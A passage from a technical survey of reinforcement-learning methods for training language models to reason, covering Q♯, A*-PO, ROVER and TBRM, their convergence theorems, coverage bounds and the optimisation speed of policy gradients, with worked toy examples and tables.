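The soft value of a prefix depends only on the scores that the reference model gets from there, so evaluating the reference model is enough to find the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, built an algorithm on this fact that never changes the reference model's weights. A second, usually smaller network estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that the reference model finishes correctly after token $a$ follows prefix $s$. During generation, the algorithm reweights the reference model's next-token probabilities:

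$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\bigl[\,1 - p(s,a) + p(s,a)\,e^{1/\beta}\,\bigr].$$

In the two-token problem with $\beta = 1$, the factor in brackets is 2.375 for A and 1.344 for B. Since the reference model picks each half the time, A gets a probability of $2.375/3.718 = 0.639$, the same as under the optimal policy. The network's estimates don't depend on $\beta$, so the user can choose the strength of the penalty after training.

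To collect training data, the guided policy generates a response up to a random point, and the reference model generates the rest. Every prefix after the switch is added to a growing dataset and labeled with the final score. The network learns to predict these labels by ordinary classification, and the procedure repeats with the improved guidance. The reference model must finish the responses because the network estimates that model's success rate. Starting with the guided policy adds prefixes that the reference model rarely generates, where the network must also be accurate. The target stays the same in every round and involves no bootstrapping. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after the second round.

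An earlier method, controlled decoding, also guides a frozen model by its success rates, but it uses the factor $e^{p/\beta}$, which is not optimal for the KL-regularised objective. In the two-token problem with $\beta = 0.1$, controlled decoding opens with A 99.8% of the time, compared with 80% for the optimal policy. Both almost always succeed, but controlled decoding nearly eliminates the correct response "B x" and moves further from the reference model. It also moved further when guiding an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, with a KL divergence of 26.8, compared with 8.7 for Q♯. The model solved 43.9% of the problems without guidance, 45.3% with controlled decoding and 46.7% with Q♯. A 1-billion-parameter guiding network also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 60.6% to 63.1%.

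These gains are modest, and the mathematics experiments don't include PPO or GRPO. Zhou and colleagues did compare Q♯ with policy gradients on a synthetic task, finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. In pretraining on this task, the model learns to pick one of the $d$ arms at random and follow it, a shortcut that is right $1/d$ of the time. REINFORCE never raised accuracy above that level, while Q♯ and controlled decoding came close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut is hard for a network to unlearn. Methods that leave the network unchanged and add a second one avoid this problem.

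Their guarantee for scores of 0 and 1 bounds the total shortfall over $K$ rounds:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_\beta - V_\beta^{\pi_k}\bigr) \lesssim A\left(\sqrt{C \sum_{h,k} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]} + C \max \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Here $V_\beta^{\pi_k}$ is the penalised score of the policy in round $k$, $A$ is the number of possible tokens, $h$ runs over positions in the response, and $C$ measures how hard the success rates are to learn. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true success rates, but not the stronger conditions that bootstrapping usually requires. The average shortfall per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

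The terms in $1/p$ are a problem for language models, because the bound is infinite if the reference model can write even one token after which success is impossible. The end-of-response token is one such token whenever the model hasn't given an answer yet. A more general version of the theorem stays finite in this case, but it contains a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in the experiments.

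### A baseline computed before training: A\*-PO

A\*-PO also evaluates the reference model, but only at the prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the algorithm into two stages. In the first, the reference model writes $N$ responses to every training prompt, and the algorithm estimates the soft value $\widehat V$ from their scores, using the same formula as Kimi k1.5 with coefficient $\beta_1$.

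In the second stage, the current policy writes one response per prompt, and the algorithm takes gradient steps on

$$\bigl(\beta_2\,\rho(\tau) - r + \widehat V\bigr)^2,$$

where $\rho(\tau)$ is again the total log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The squared loss also has the same shape as Kimi k1.5's, but Kimi k1.5 makes a new estimate from each group of responses.

Brantley and colleagues point out that the algorithm isn't policy iteration, because it never estimates the current policy's advantage. The evaluation is fixed, but the policy still improves step by step by training on its own new responses. Each step weights the log-probability gradients of all tokens in a response in proportion to $r - \widehat V - \beta_2\,\rho(\tau)$. This is REINFORCE with a KL penalty and a baseline that stays constant during training.

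The experiments used $N = 8$, $\beta_1 = 0.5$ and $\beta_2 = 0.001$. The choice of $\beta_1$ determines the baseline:

| Correct out of 8 | Very large $\beta_1$ | $\beta_1 = 0.5$ | $\beta_1$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A very large $\beta_1$ sets the baseline to the reference model's success rate, which becomes too low as the policy improves. A $\beta_1$ near 0 sets it to 1 for any problem the reference model solved at least once, which is too high at the start. An intermediate $\beta_1$ works better, probably because its baseline lies between these two. Accuracy rose as Brantley and colleagues lowered $\beta_1$ towards 1/8, but they warn that even lower values would make the baseline too optimistic.

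With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, A\*-PO reached 76.2% on MATH500, compared with 73.2% for GRPO and 74.4% for PPO, and it trained in 11 hours instead of about 20. GRPO used only two responses per prompt in this comparison. When a model succeeds half the time, half of such pairs have equal scores and provide no training signal. On longer responses of up to 16,384 tokens, the three methods were nearly equal in accuracy, but A\*-PO took 49 hours and the other two about 90. The first stage also identifies problems that the reference model never solves, and leaving out those with no correct response in eight attempts cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy.

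The theory covers a single $\beta$ for both stages. If the optimal policy is among those the model can represent, and the reference model solves every prompt with probability at least $v > 0$, the learned policies approach the optimum without any special exploration. One part of the error is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\min\{e^{1/\beta} - 1,\; 1/v\}^2}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

so halving it takes 16 times as many reference responses. The rest shrinks with the number of training rounds, provided the optimiser's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy.

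With the settings used in practice, training no longer targets this optimum. For a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, $\widehat V$ is 0.72, so the loss is zero for a correct response only if its log-ratio is $0.28/0.001 = 280$. No policy can achieve this for typical correct responses, because their probabilities would have to exceed 1. The experiments therefore support $\widehat V$ as a low-compute baseline but provide little evidence about the theorem.

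### Why the values of random typing are enough

He and colleagues go further and evaluate a policy that picks each token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, regardless of the problem. Let $Q^u(s,a)$ be the probability of a correct response if $a$ follows the prefix $s$ and this policy picks every later token. They prove that always taking the token with the highest $Q^u$ is optimal.

If a correct ending can follow $(s,a)$, choosing tokens at random has some chance of reaching it, so $Q^u(s,a) > 0$. Otherwise, $Q^u(s,a) = 0$. If the prompt has a correct response, some first token has a positive value, so the token with the highest value must have one too. A correct ending is still possible after this token, so the same argument applies to every later token, and the response must be correct when it ends.

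This argument holds for any policy that gives every token a positive probability, as a language model's softmax does, not just for uniformly random choices. In this decision problem, one exact evaluation of the untrained model followed by one greedy improvement would therefore reach the optimum.

### Which assumptions the proof needs

He et al. state the theorem for trees, but the proof requires only a limit on sequence length. It also works when different routes lead to the same state, provided the values account for the number of steps left. In a toy problem where routes merge this way, He et al. still found every correct sequence.

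Whether steps are deterministic matters. Suppose one action leads to a coin flip that no later choice can influence, and another leads to a choice among ten actions, one of which always succeeds. Random play succeeds 50% of the time after the first action and 10% after the second, but the second is better because a good player can then succeed every time. Agents that use tools or browse the web can face such situations.

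The proof also needs scores with only two levels. Suppose token A can lead to endings worth 1 and 0, and token B to two endings worth 0.6 each. The random-policy values are

$$Q^u(A) = \frac{1 + 0}{2} = 0.5, \qquad Q^u(B) = \frac{0.6 + 0.6}{2} = 0.6.$$

The greedy policy picks B and earns 0.6, although it could have earned 1 after A. A positive value still means that some reward is possible, but the action with the highest value may not lead to the highest reward. Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to argue against controlled decoding. One branch always earns 0.1 and the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 under the reference model, so plain values favour the first branch.

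Soft values avoid this mistake when the penalty is light. With random typing as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the soft value of A is $0.1 \log(0.5e^{10} + 0.5) = 0.93$ and that of B is 0.6. Graded scores are common, such as when a program gets partial credit for passing some of its tests, or when a training run adds a length penalty, as DAPO does.

He and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards at intermediate steps, but only if every path after a good token, even one that ends in failure, earns more than every path after a bad token. Rewards with this property already separate good tokens from bad ones.

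### Softmax sampling and diversity

The greedy policy always produces the same response. To keep several correct ones, He and colleagues sample from a softmax over the values,

$$\pi_\kappa(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^u(s,a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^u(s,a')/\kappa}},$$

with a temperature $\kappa$. Their second theorem bounds how much accuracy this costs. Call a token dead if no correct ending can follow it. Every failed response contains one step where the model had both dead and live tokens to choose from and picked a dead one. If a prefix has $N(s)$ dead tokens, the chance of picking one is at most $N(s)/(N(s) + e^{\max_a Q^u(s,a)/\kappa})$. Adding this up over the set $P$ of all such prefixes gives, for scores of 0 and 1,

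$$V^{\pi_\kappa}(s_1) \;\geq\; 1 - \sum_{s \in P} \Pr(s)\,\frac{N(s)}{N(s) + e^{\max_a Q^u(s,a)/\kappa}},$$

where $\Pr(s)$ is the probability that the sampler reaches $s$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the bound approaches 1.

The theorem guarantees little at higher temperatures, as an example from the paper shows. The model writes three letters from A to D, and the correct sequences are ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA. Under the random policy, the values of the correct first, second and third letters are about 0.06, 0.25 and 1. He and colleagues report that sampling at temperature $\kappa = 1$ finds all four sequences with 100% success. Any first letter can start a correct sequence, but by the softmax formula the second letter is right with probability $e^{0.25}/(e^{0.25} + 3) = 0.30$ and the third with probability $e/(e + 3) = 0.48$, so only 14% of samples are correct. Reaching 99% would take a temperature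 of about 0.04.

Sampling in direct proportion to $Q^u$ would produce the reported result. Dead tokens would have zero probability, and each of the four correct sequences would appear a quarter of the time. This is also the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective as $\beta$ approaches zero, with random typing as the reference model, because the factor in Q♯ then becomes proportional to the success rate.

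### Random values of real responses

For a language model, the values of a policy that picks tokens uniformly at random are too small to estimate by sampling. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, responses are limited to 8,000 tokens, and the final answer takes ten tokens to write, including the end marker. The probability of writing those ten tokens at any given point is $10^{-50}$. Over the whole response, the chance of success is at most about $8 \times 10^{-47}$, so it would take more than $10^{46}$ samples on average to see one success. If the answer had to follow one particular derivation of 1,000 tokens, the probability of writing that derivation would be $10^{-5000}$.

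Even exact values would not help a model to reason. If the program checks only the final answer, nearly every token has a positive value, whether or not the reasoning so far is sound, because the model can always write the right answer next. The first token of the answer has the highest value, about $10^{-45}$, because only nine more tokens then have to be right. The greedy policy would therefore skip the reasoning and print the correct answer immediately, so computing these values is at least as hard as solving the problem.

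Softmax sampling would fail for the opposite reason. At $\kappa = 1$, differences of $10^{-45}$ have almost no effect on the probabilities, so its output would also be random.

### What ROVER computes

ROVER (Random Policy Valuation for Diverse Reasoning), the practical algorithm of He and colleagues, does not attempt to estimate these values. In each round, it stores a copy of the current policy as $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which writes a group of responses to each prompt, eight in the mathematics experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score to get a centred reward, $\tilde r$. It defines the action value as

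$$Q(s,a) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

and moves it, at every token of every response, towards the target

$$\widehat Q(s_t,a_t) = \tilde r + Q'(s_{t+1}), \qquad Q'(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal V} Q(s,a),$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. The plain average in $Q'$ is what remains of the random policy.

| | Theorem | ROVER |
|---|---|---|
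| Policy that finishes the response | Uniformly random | Current model |
| Reward | 1 or 0, at the end | Score minus the group's mean, at every token |
| Action value | Probability of a correct ending | Log-ratio to the latest policy |
| Target during training | Fixed | New in every round |

Sampling responses from the current model would not by itself stop ROVER from evaluating a fixed policy, because a one-step target can evaluate one policy on responses from another. But ROVER also gives $\tilde r$ to every token, and $\tilde r$ measures how the current model's response turned out compared with its other attempts. The target therefore depends on the current policy, so ROVER still alternates between evaluating that policy and improving it.

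He and colleagues describe the connection to policy gradients themselves. The squared error moves the weights in the direction

$$\bigl(\tilde r + Q'(s_{t+1}) - \kappa \log w_t\bigr)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

up to a constant factor, where $w_t$ is the importance ratio. They note that without $Q'$, and for small policy changes, this is approximately GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For the first update on each batch the match is exact, whatever the role of $Q'$, because the policy still equals its stored copy and all the log-ratios are zero. With a batch of 128 prompts split into parts of 32, that applies to one update in four.

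On the later updates, the term $-\kappa \log w_t$ acts like soft clipping. At $\kappa = 1$, and leaving $Q'$ aside, the update stops increasing the probability of a token with a centred reward of +0.5 once that probability has grown by a factor of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$. At $\kappa = 0.001$, this restraint almost disappears, and training on arithmetic puzzles became unstable. On competition mathematics, a $\kappa$ of 0.01 improved single-attempt accuracy but reduced the variety of solutions. The second theorem describes this trade-off, but a weaker restraint on policy changes could also produce it.

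$Q'$ does not measure the chance of success. Written out, it is

$$Q'(s) = \kappa\,\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\bigr],$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution over next tokens after $s$. It is positive if the policy at the next prefix has moved closer to uniform since the start of the round, and negative if it has become more decided. Suppose earlier updates raised the likeliest next token from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowered all others by a fifth. At $\kappa = 1$, $Q'$ is then about −0.22, which cancels almost half of a centred reward of +0.5. ROVER thus gives extra credit to tokens that lead to places where the model is keeping its options open.

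When He and colleagues removed this term while training a 4-billion-parameter model, the responses became shorter and much less varied, and accuracy over many attempts fell sharply. Multiplying the term by 0.2 made little difference, and multiplying it by 5 made the results worse. The full method outperformed GRPO and DAPO on competition mathematics, but the theorem explains little of this success because it concerns values that ROVER never estimates, and the term that represents the random policy in the algorithm acts more like a reward for uncertainty.

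Adding an entropy bonus, an ordinary reward for uncertainty, to GRPO did not have the same effect. When He and colleagues tried it, the policy's entropy more than doubled, but accuracy fell slightly. They tested only one bonus strength, and entropy stayed well below ROVER's. They acknowledge that their practical algorithm is an approximation and leave closing the gap with the theory to future work.

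## What can be proved about each family?

Both families have convergence proofs, but the strongest ones hold only for tables that store a separate number for every prefix or response. Results for neural networks require strong assumptions about what the network can represent or how training will go. Most bounds in either family also get worse as the starting model's success rate falls.

### Q-learning, in a table and outside one

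Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the optimal values, even with random transitions, if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. The argument is short for the tree of prefixes. The target for a last token is its score, which never changes, so each visit multiplies the error in that token's estimate by $1-\eta$. Accurate estimates then spread back to the prompt, one token at a time.

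No training run can visit every prefix, so a network has to estimate many values with the same weights. This is function approximation, and Q-learning can diverge when it is combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data. Suppose a single weight $w$ determines two estimates in the two-token problem, $w$ for opening with A and $2w$ for x after A. The data are old responses "A y", all with a score of 0, and the estimate for y is already 0. The target for A is the best continuation, $2w$, so each update changes the weight to

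$$w + \eta\,(2w - w) = (1+\eta)\,w.$$

The estimate for A starts at 0.01 and, with $\eta = 0.1$, reaches 138 after a hundred updates, although no response can score more than 1.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this growth. If the estimates were stored in a table, the estimate for A would move to the estimate for x and stay there. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed score of 0. With on-policy data, a model that acts on its estimates would write "A x" and receive the true score of x. If that score were 0, the correction to x would outweigh the error from A, and $w$ would shrink.

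### Squared residuals and the second sample

Q-learning treats its target as a constant during each update. Bellman residual minimisation, the older method that TBRM builds on, also differentiates through the target. In the example, its loss is $(w - 2w)^2 = w^2$, and gradient descent reduces $w$ to zero.

*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) analyses this method for optimal values. When the values are stored in a table, the loss built on soft values has a single stationary point, the correct solution, and gradient descent with a small enough constant step converges to it geometrically. When the estimates are linear functions of fixed features, gradient descent is still certain to reach a stationary point, whereas the usual alternative, projected value iteration, may not converge. But there may be several stationary points, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that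 the one gradient descent reaches gives a good policy.

A small residual also doesn't guarantee a small error in the values. Lee and Yang bound this error by the size of the residual times $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Text generation is undiscounted, so this bound is infinite. For finite responses, adding up the residuals along a path gives a finite bound, but with 2,048 tokens and a residual of 0.001 at each, the bound on the error at the prompt is about 2, while the values only range from 0 to 1. The residuals also have to be small for tokens that the data don't contain. If the data consist only of "A y" with a score of 0, estimates of 0.9 for A, 0.9 for x and 0 for y leave no residual on the data, even if "A x" is a wrong answer. Lee and Yang cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues showing that, for similar reasons, the Bellman error is a poor proxy for the error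 in the values.

Random transitions cause a further problem. If the next state $s'$ is random, the average squared residual splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r + V(s') - Q)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[r + V(s')] - Q\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl[r + V(s')\bigr].$$

Only the first part measures a violation of the Bellman equation. The second penalises the learner for giving different values to different next states, even when their true values differ. Suppose an agent's tool call leads with equal probability to a state that always ends in success or to one that always ends in failure. The true values of these states are 1 and 0, but minimising the squared residuals over both steps gives 0.75 and 0.25. An unbiased gradient of the first part alone needs two independent samples of the next state after the same action, but a learner usually gets only one. This is called the double-sampling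 problem.

Transitions in text generation are deterministic, so a second sample would be identical to the first and the bias disappears. Saleh and Jiang observed this for deterministic problems in general in 2019. A noisy answer checker causes no problem either, because the variance of its score doesn't depend on the network's weights. The bias returns when an agent receives unpredictable replies from a website or a user.

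*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the theory is much simpler for deterministic problems. Its algorithm for random transitions trains a second set of functions to subtract the variance. This algorithm requires Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the model class gives a function that the second set can represent. The algorithm for deterministic problems squares one residual per response, as TBRM does, and needs only realizability, which means that the class contains the optimal $Q$. Realizability is easier to satisfy because it still holds when the class is enlarged.

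### What TBRM's theorem states

Yuan and colleagues prove a guarantee for TBRM with $N$ responses drawn independently from a data policy $\mu$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi_\beta$ the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. With high probability,

$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; \tilde O\left(\sqrt{H\,C(\mu)\left(\beta^2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}} + \frac{H^2 d}{N}\right)}\right).$$

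The left side is the shortfall in penalised score, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. $H$ is the horizon, the maximum number of tokens in a response. The optimisation error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the gap between the final loss on the data and the lowest loss any weights could achieve, and $d$ is the dimension of the model, in effect its number of weights. $C(\mu)$ measures coverage, or how well the data represent the responses other policies would write. It equals 1 if all policies in the class write the same responses as $\mu$ and grows as they concentrate on responses $\mu$ rarely produces.

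The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the optimal $Q$ exactly, and that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the weights. It doesn't require the data to come from the current policy.

The first step of the proof turns a shortfall in score into a residual. Let $f(\tau) = v_{\hat\theta}(s_1) + \rho(\tau) - r/\beta$ be TBRM's residual for a response under the learned weights $\hat\theta$. By the definition of the objective, the learned policy's penalised score for a prompt is $\beta v_{\hat\theta}(s_1) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f]$. The optimal policy's score is at most the same expression with its own average of $f$. Subtracting one from the other removes the value at the prompt:

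$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; \beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[f]\bigr).$$

If the residual averages to nearly zero under both $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_\beta$, the learned policy is nearly optimal. But training makes the residual small only on responses from $\mu$, so the rest of the proof has to show that it is then also small under the other two policies.

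### From the data to other policies

The tool for this step comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, in which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from a reward for every step (process supervision) with learning from only the total reward at the end (outcome supervision). They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the observed total. They prove that, with good coverage, learning from totals takes more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon.

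The difficulty is that errors on single steps can cancel in the total and reappear under another policy. Jia and colleagues solve it with the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma, which Yuan and colleagues simplify and sharpen. For any function $f(s,a)$ of single steps, the new version reads

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{h} f(s_h,a_h)\Bigr]\Bigr)^2 \leq \Bigl(1 + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \chi^2\bigl(d^{\pi}_h \,\|\, d^{\mu}_h\bigr)\Bigr)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{h} f(s_h,a_h)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

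Here $d^{\pi}_h$ is the distribution of the state and action at step $h$ under $\pi$. The divergence $\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average of the ratio $P/Q$ over samples from $P$, minus 1. The left side concerns the new policy, and the last factor is the squared total that training makes small. Yuan and colleagues reduce the dependence on the horizon from $H^3$ to $H$.

The lemma matters when many routes lead to the same state. Suppose a robot makes 20 choices between two actions and its state is only the number of choices made so far. The data policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step the new policy is twice as likely as the data policy to take the first action, so each $\chi^2$ is 1 and the lemma's factor is 21. Comparing whole trajectories would give $2^{20}$, about a million. The lemma's factor is smaller because frequently visited states determine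 the partial sums. If different routes to a state had different partial sums, the totals would vary too, and that variation would show up in training.

In text, each prefix can be reached in only one way. The state at the last token contains everything written before it, so the distribution of the last state and action is the distribution of whole responses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in token-level preference training, state-wise coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability", meaning coverage of whole responses.

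For single-turn text, a standard inequality does at least as well as the lemma. Let $f(\tau)$ be the total for a response. Writing the average under $\pi$ as an average under $\mu$ weighted by $\pi/\mu$, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)]\bigr)^2 \leq \bigl(1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(\tau)^2].$$

The lemma's factor already contains this $\chi^2$ as its last term, along with a $\chi^2$ term for each earlier token. The first $H$ in TBRM's bound is therefore unnecessary for text, but the bound still depends on the distribution shift over whole responses. Yuan and colleagues are right that TBRM's bound includes only state-wise shift, but in text that shift is as large as the shift over whole responses. This is true both for TBRM and for methods that square each token's residual separately.

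### How bad is coverage in text?

The theorem's $C(\mu)$ takes the worst case over every policy the model could represent, including one that always writes the same rare response. If the data policy gives each token of a 2,048-token response a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-198}$, and $C(\mu)$ can be around $10^{198}$.

The proof requires the data to cover only two policies, the optimal one and the learned one. Coverage of the optimal policy is much better. With scores of 1 and 0 and a small $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct response by about $1/p$, where $p$ is the reference model's success rate. If the data come from the reference model, the coverage factor is therefore only about $1/p$, regardless of response length. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the factor is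 about 100.

The learned policy may be harder to cover. The factor $1+\chi^2$ is never smaller than the exponential of the KL divergence. Q♯'s policy on the MATH problems had a KL divergence of 8.7 from its reference model, which would make the factor at least 6,000. Sampling new responses in every round keeps the data close to the current policy, but the data are then no longer independent samples from a single fixed policy.

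The algorithm of Chen and colleagues collects its own data. In each round, it picks the value function that predicts the highest score at the prompt from those that fit the responses so far, an approach known as optimism. The guarantee depends on coverability, the coverage that the best possible data distribution would achieve for all policies in the class. Coverability can also be very large for text. If the class contains a thousand policies that each always write a different response, any data distribution gives at least one of those responses a probability of 1/1,000 or less, so coverability is at least 1,000. The number of rounds also grows with $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. With $H = 2{,}048$ tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor alone is about $2 \times 10^{15}$.

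Chen and colleagues also prove that totals can be much less informative than step rewards. In a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown parameters, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts suffice with a reward for each step, while learning from totals takes a number exponential in $d$. This doesn't contradict the result of Jia and colleagues, which assumes good coverage. It also has little bearing on ordinary verifiable rewards, where a program scores only the finished response. Every earlier reward is known to be zero, so the total gives the same information as the step rewards.

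### Putting numbers into the bound

Yuan and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model for 760 steps, with 128 prompts per step and up to four responses per prompt, which gives at most 389,120 responses. The next table shows the bound on the shortfall when one considers only the term $H^2 d/N$ and assumes perfect coverage, perfect optimisation and hidden constants equal to 1. The second column repeats the calculation for an add-on of 3 million weights, the size that matched full training in Thinking Machines' experiment.

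| Version of the bound | 1.5 billion weights | 3 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 5.8 million | 260,000 |
| Without the first $H$, which text doesn't need | 127,000 | 5,700 |
| Without any factor of $H$ | 62 | 2.8 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative here, because the untrained model's shortfall is already at most 1. The bound in the last row is unproved and still uninformative. Bounds that depend on the number of parameters are often uninformative for large networks, so this isn't evidence that TBRM works badly, but it does mean that the theorem can't explain why TBRM works.

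The optimisation error is a separate difficulty. With $\beta = 0.002$, the loss reaches zero only if the total log-ratios of correct and wrong responses to a prompt differ by 500. If a model still solves a prompt half the time and its log-ratios remain small, even the best value for that prompt leaves $\beta^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ at about 0.25. This gives a bound of 23 as stated, or 0.5 without the first $H$. The algorithm also takes only one gradient step on each batch, whereas the theorem applies to weights that nearly minimise the loss on all the data.

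Realizability is a strong assumption at this $\beta$ because it requires some setting of 1.5 billion weights to reproduce the optimal policy's behavior. That policy practically never fails on a problem that the reference model can solve at all, and it recovers from any prefix with a plausible correct continuation. Yuan and colleagues note that the assumption can be relaxed to hold approximately, but the approximation error then enters the bound.

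The restriction to the KL-regularised optimum matters less. At $\beta = 0.002$ the penalty is so light that a policy close to this optimum would have to be accurate, whereas at $\beta = 1$ even a perfect guarantee would ensure a success rate of only 73% in the two-token problem.

The theorem does support minimising the loss over the policy and the value at the prompt together. Yuan and colleagues compare this with a variant that fits the policy with the value held fixed, then updates the value. Their example has two responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and sets $\beta$ to 0.1. The model can represent only the uniform policy and the optimal one. With the value held at its initial level of 0, the average squared residual is 50 for the uniform policy and about 87 for the optimal one, so the variant never leaves the uniform policy. TBRM's own loss is zero at the optimum. However, limiting the model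 to two policies is artificial, and a more flexible model could improve in small steps.

### Policy gradients reach the optimum in tables, sometimes very slowly

With a tabular softmax policy, gradient ascent does not get stuck, even though expected score is not a concave function of the logits. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) summarise results by Agarwal and colleagues and others for finite problems. The objective often satisfies a condition that makes every stationary point globally optimal, and gradient ascent then converges at a sublinear rate. Mei and colleagues (2020) showed that the shortfall in expected score shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ steps, with a constant that depends on how unlikely the optimal actions become during training.

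That constant can be enormous. Suppose opening with token B always earns partial credit of 0.5, while opening with token A earns 1 if x follows and 0 otherwise. The model opens with A half the time but then continues with x only 1% of the time. A followed by x earns the highest reward, but A's current action value is only 0.01, so the gradient lowers A's probability. As A becomes rarer, the model gets fewer chances to learn to follow it with x.

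With one log-odds weight for each choice, exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, x takes more than $10^{20}$ steps to become as likely as y. By then the probability of A has fallen to about $2 \times 10^{-21}$. A starts to recover only after this, and the policy eventually converges to "A x", as the theory guarantees. With sampled responses, the model would never write A again. Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that such delays can grow exponentially with the size of the problem and its horizon, even from a benign starting policy.

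This trap can occur only when scores can fall between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for passing some tests. If the problem is deterministic and every score is either 0 or 1, any opening that sometimes succeeds can be improved until it always does. Preferring B would then not lower the final score, though a low success rate would still make learning slow.

### How the success rate sets the speed

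Suk and Duan separate the two influences on the gradient. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct response to a prompt, and let $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ be the averages of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ over correct and wrong responses. Then

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\bigl(g^{+} - g^{-}\bigr).$$

The difference $g^{+} - g^{-}$ is called the gradient gap. The equation is the exact-gradient form of the earlier identity for groups of responses, and its factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the score. This variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%.

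The effect on training time is large. Suppose the gradient gap keeps a constant length of 1. The log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then rise at a rate of $p(1-p)$ under the plain policy gradient, at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and at a constant rate with steps of a fixed length. Integrating these rates gives the time to reach a success rate of 50%. Each method would have its own learning rate, so only the growth within a column is meaningful.

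| Starting success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Steps of fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |

When the success rate is ten times lower, the plain gradient requires about ten times as much training, and GRPO requires a little over three times as much. The calculation uses exact gradients, so it leaves out the extra noise from groups in which every response fails.

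TBRM also has this slowdown. On new responses from the current policy, its average update follows the gradient of the penalised score, which contains the same factor $p(1-p)$. The coefficient $1/\beta$ enlarges the updates for easy and hard prompts by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

### Steps that are too long

The gradient gives a direction, and a step that is too long can make the model worse. Suk and Duan consider a step of length $\eta$ and write $\Delta$ for the component of the gradient gap in the direction of the step. They show that the log-odds of success change by

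$$\Delta\,\eta \quad\text{with an error of at most}\quad (L + 8G^2)\,\eta^2,$$

where $G$ bounds the gradient of a response's log-probability and $L$ bounds how fast this gradient changes. The gain grows in proportion to $\eta$ and the possible loss in proportion to its square. Progress is certain if every $\eta$ is at most $\Delta/(2L + 16G^2)$, apart from a mild additional limit. After $K$ steps the success rate is then at least

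$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,e^{-M/2}}, \qquad M = \sum_{k<K} \Delta_k\,\eta_k,$$

where $p_0$ is the initial success rate. Going from 1% to 99% requires $M = 18.4$ by this bound. If $M$ grows without limit, the success rate approaches 100%. If it stays bounded and the steps shrink fast enough, training stalls below that level.

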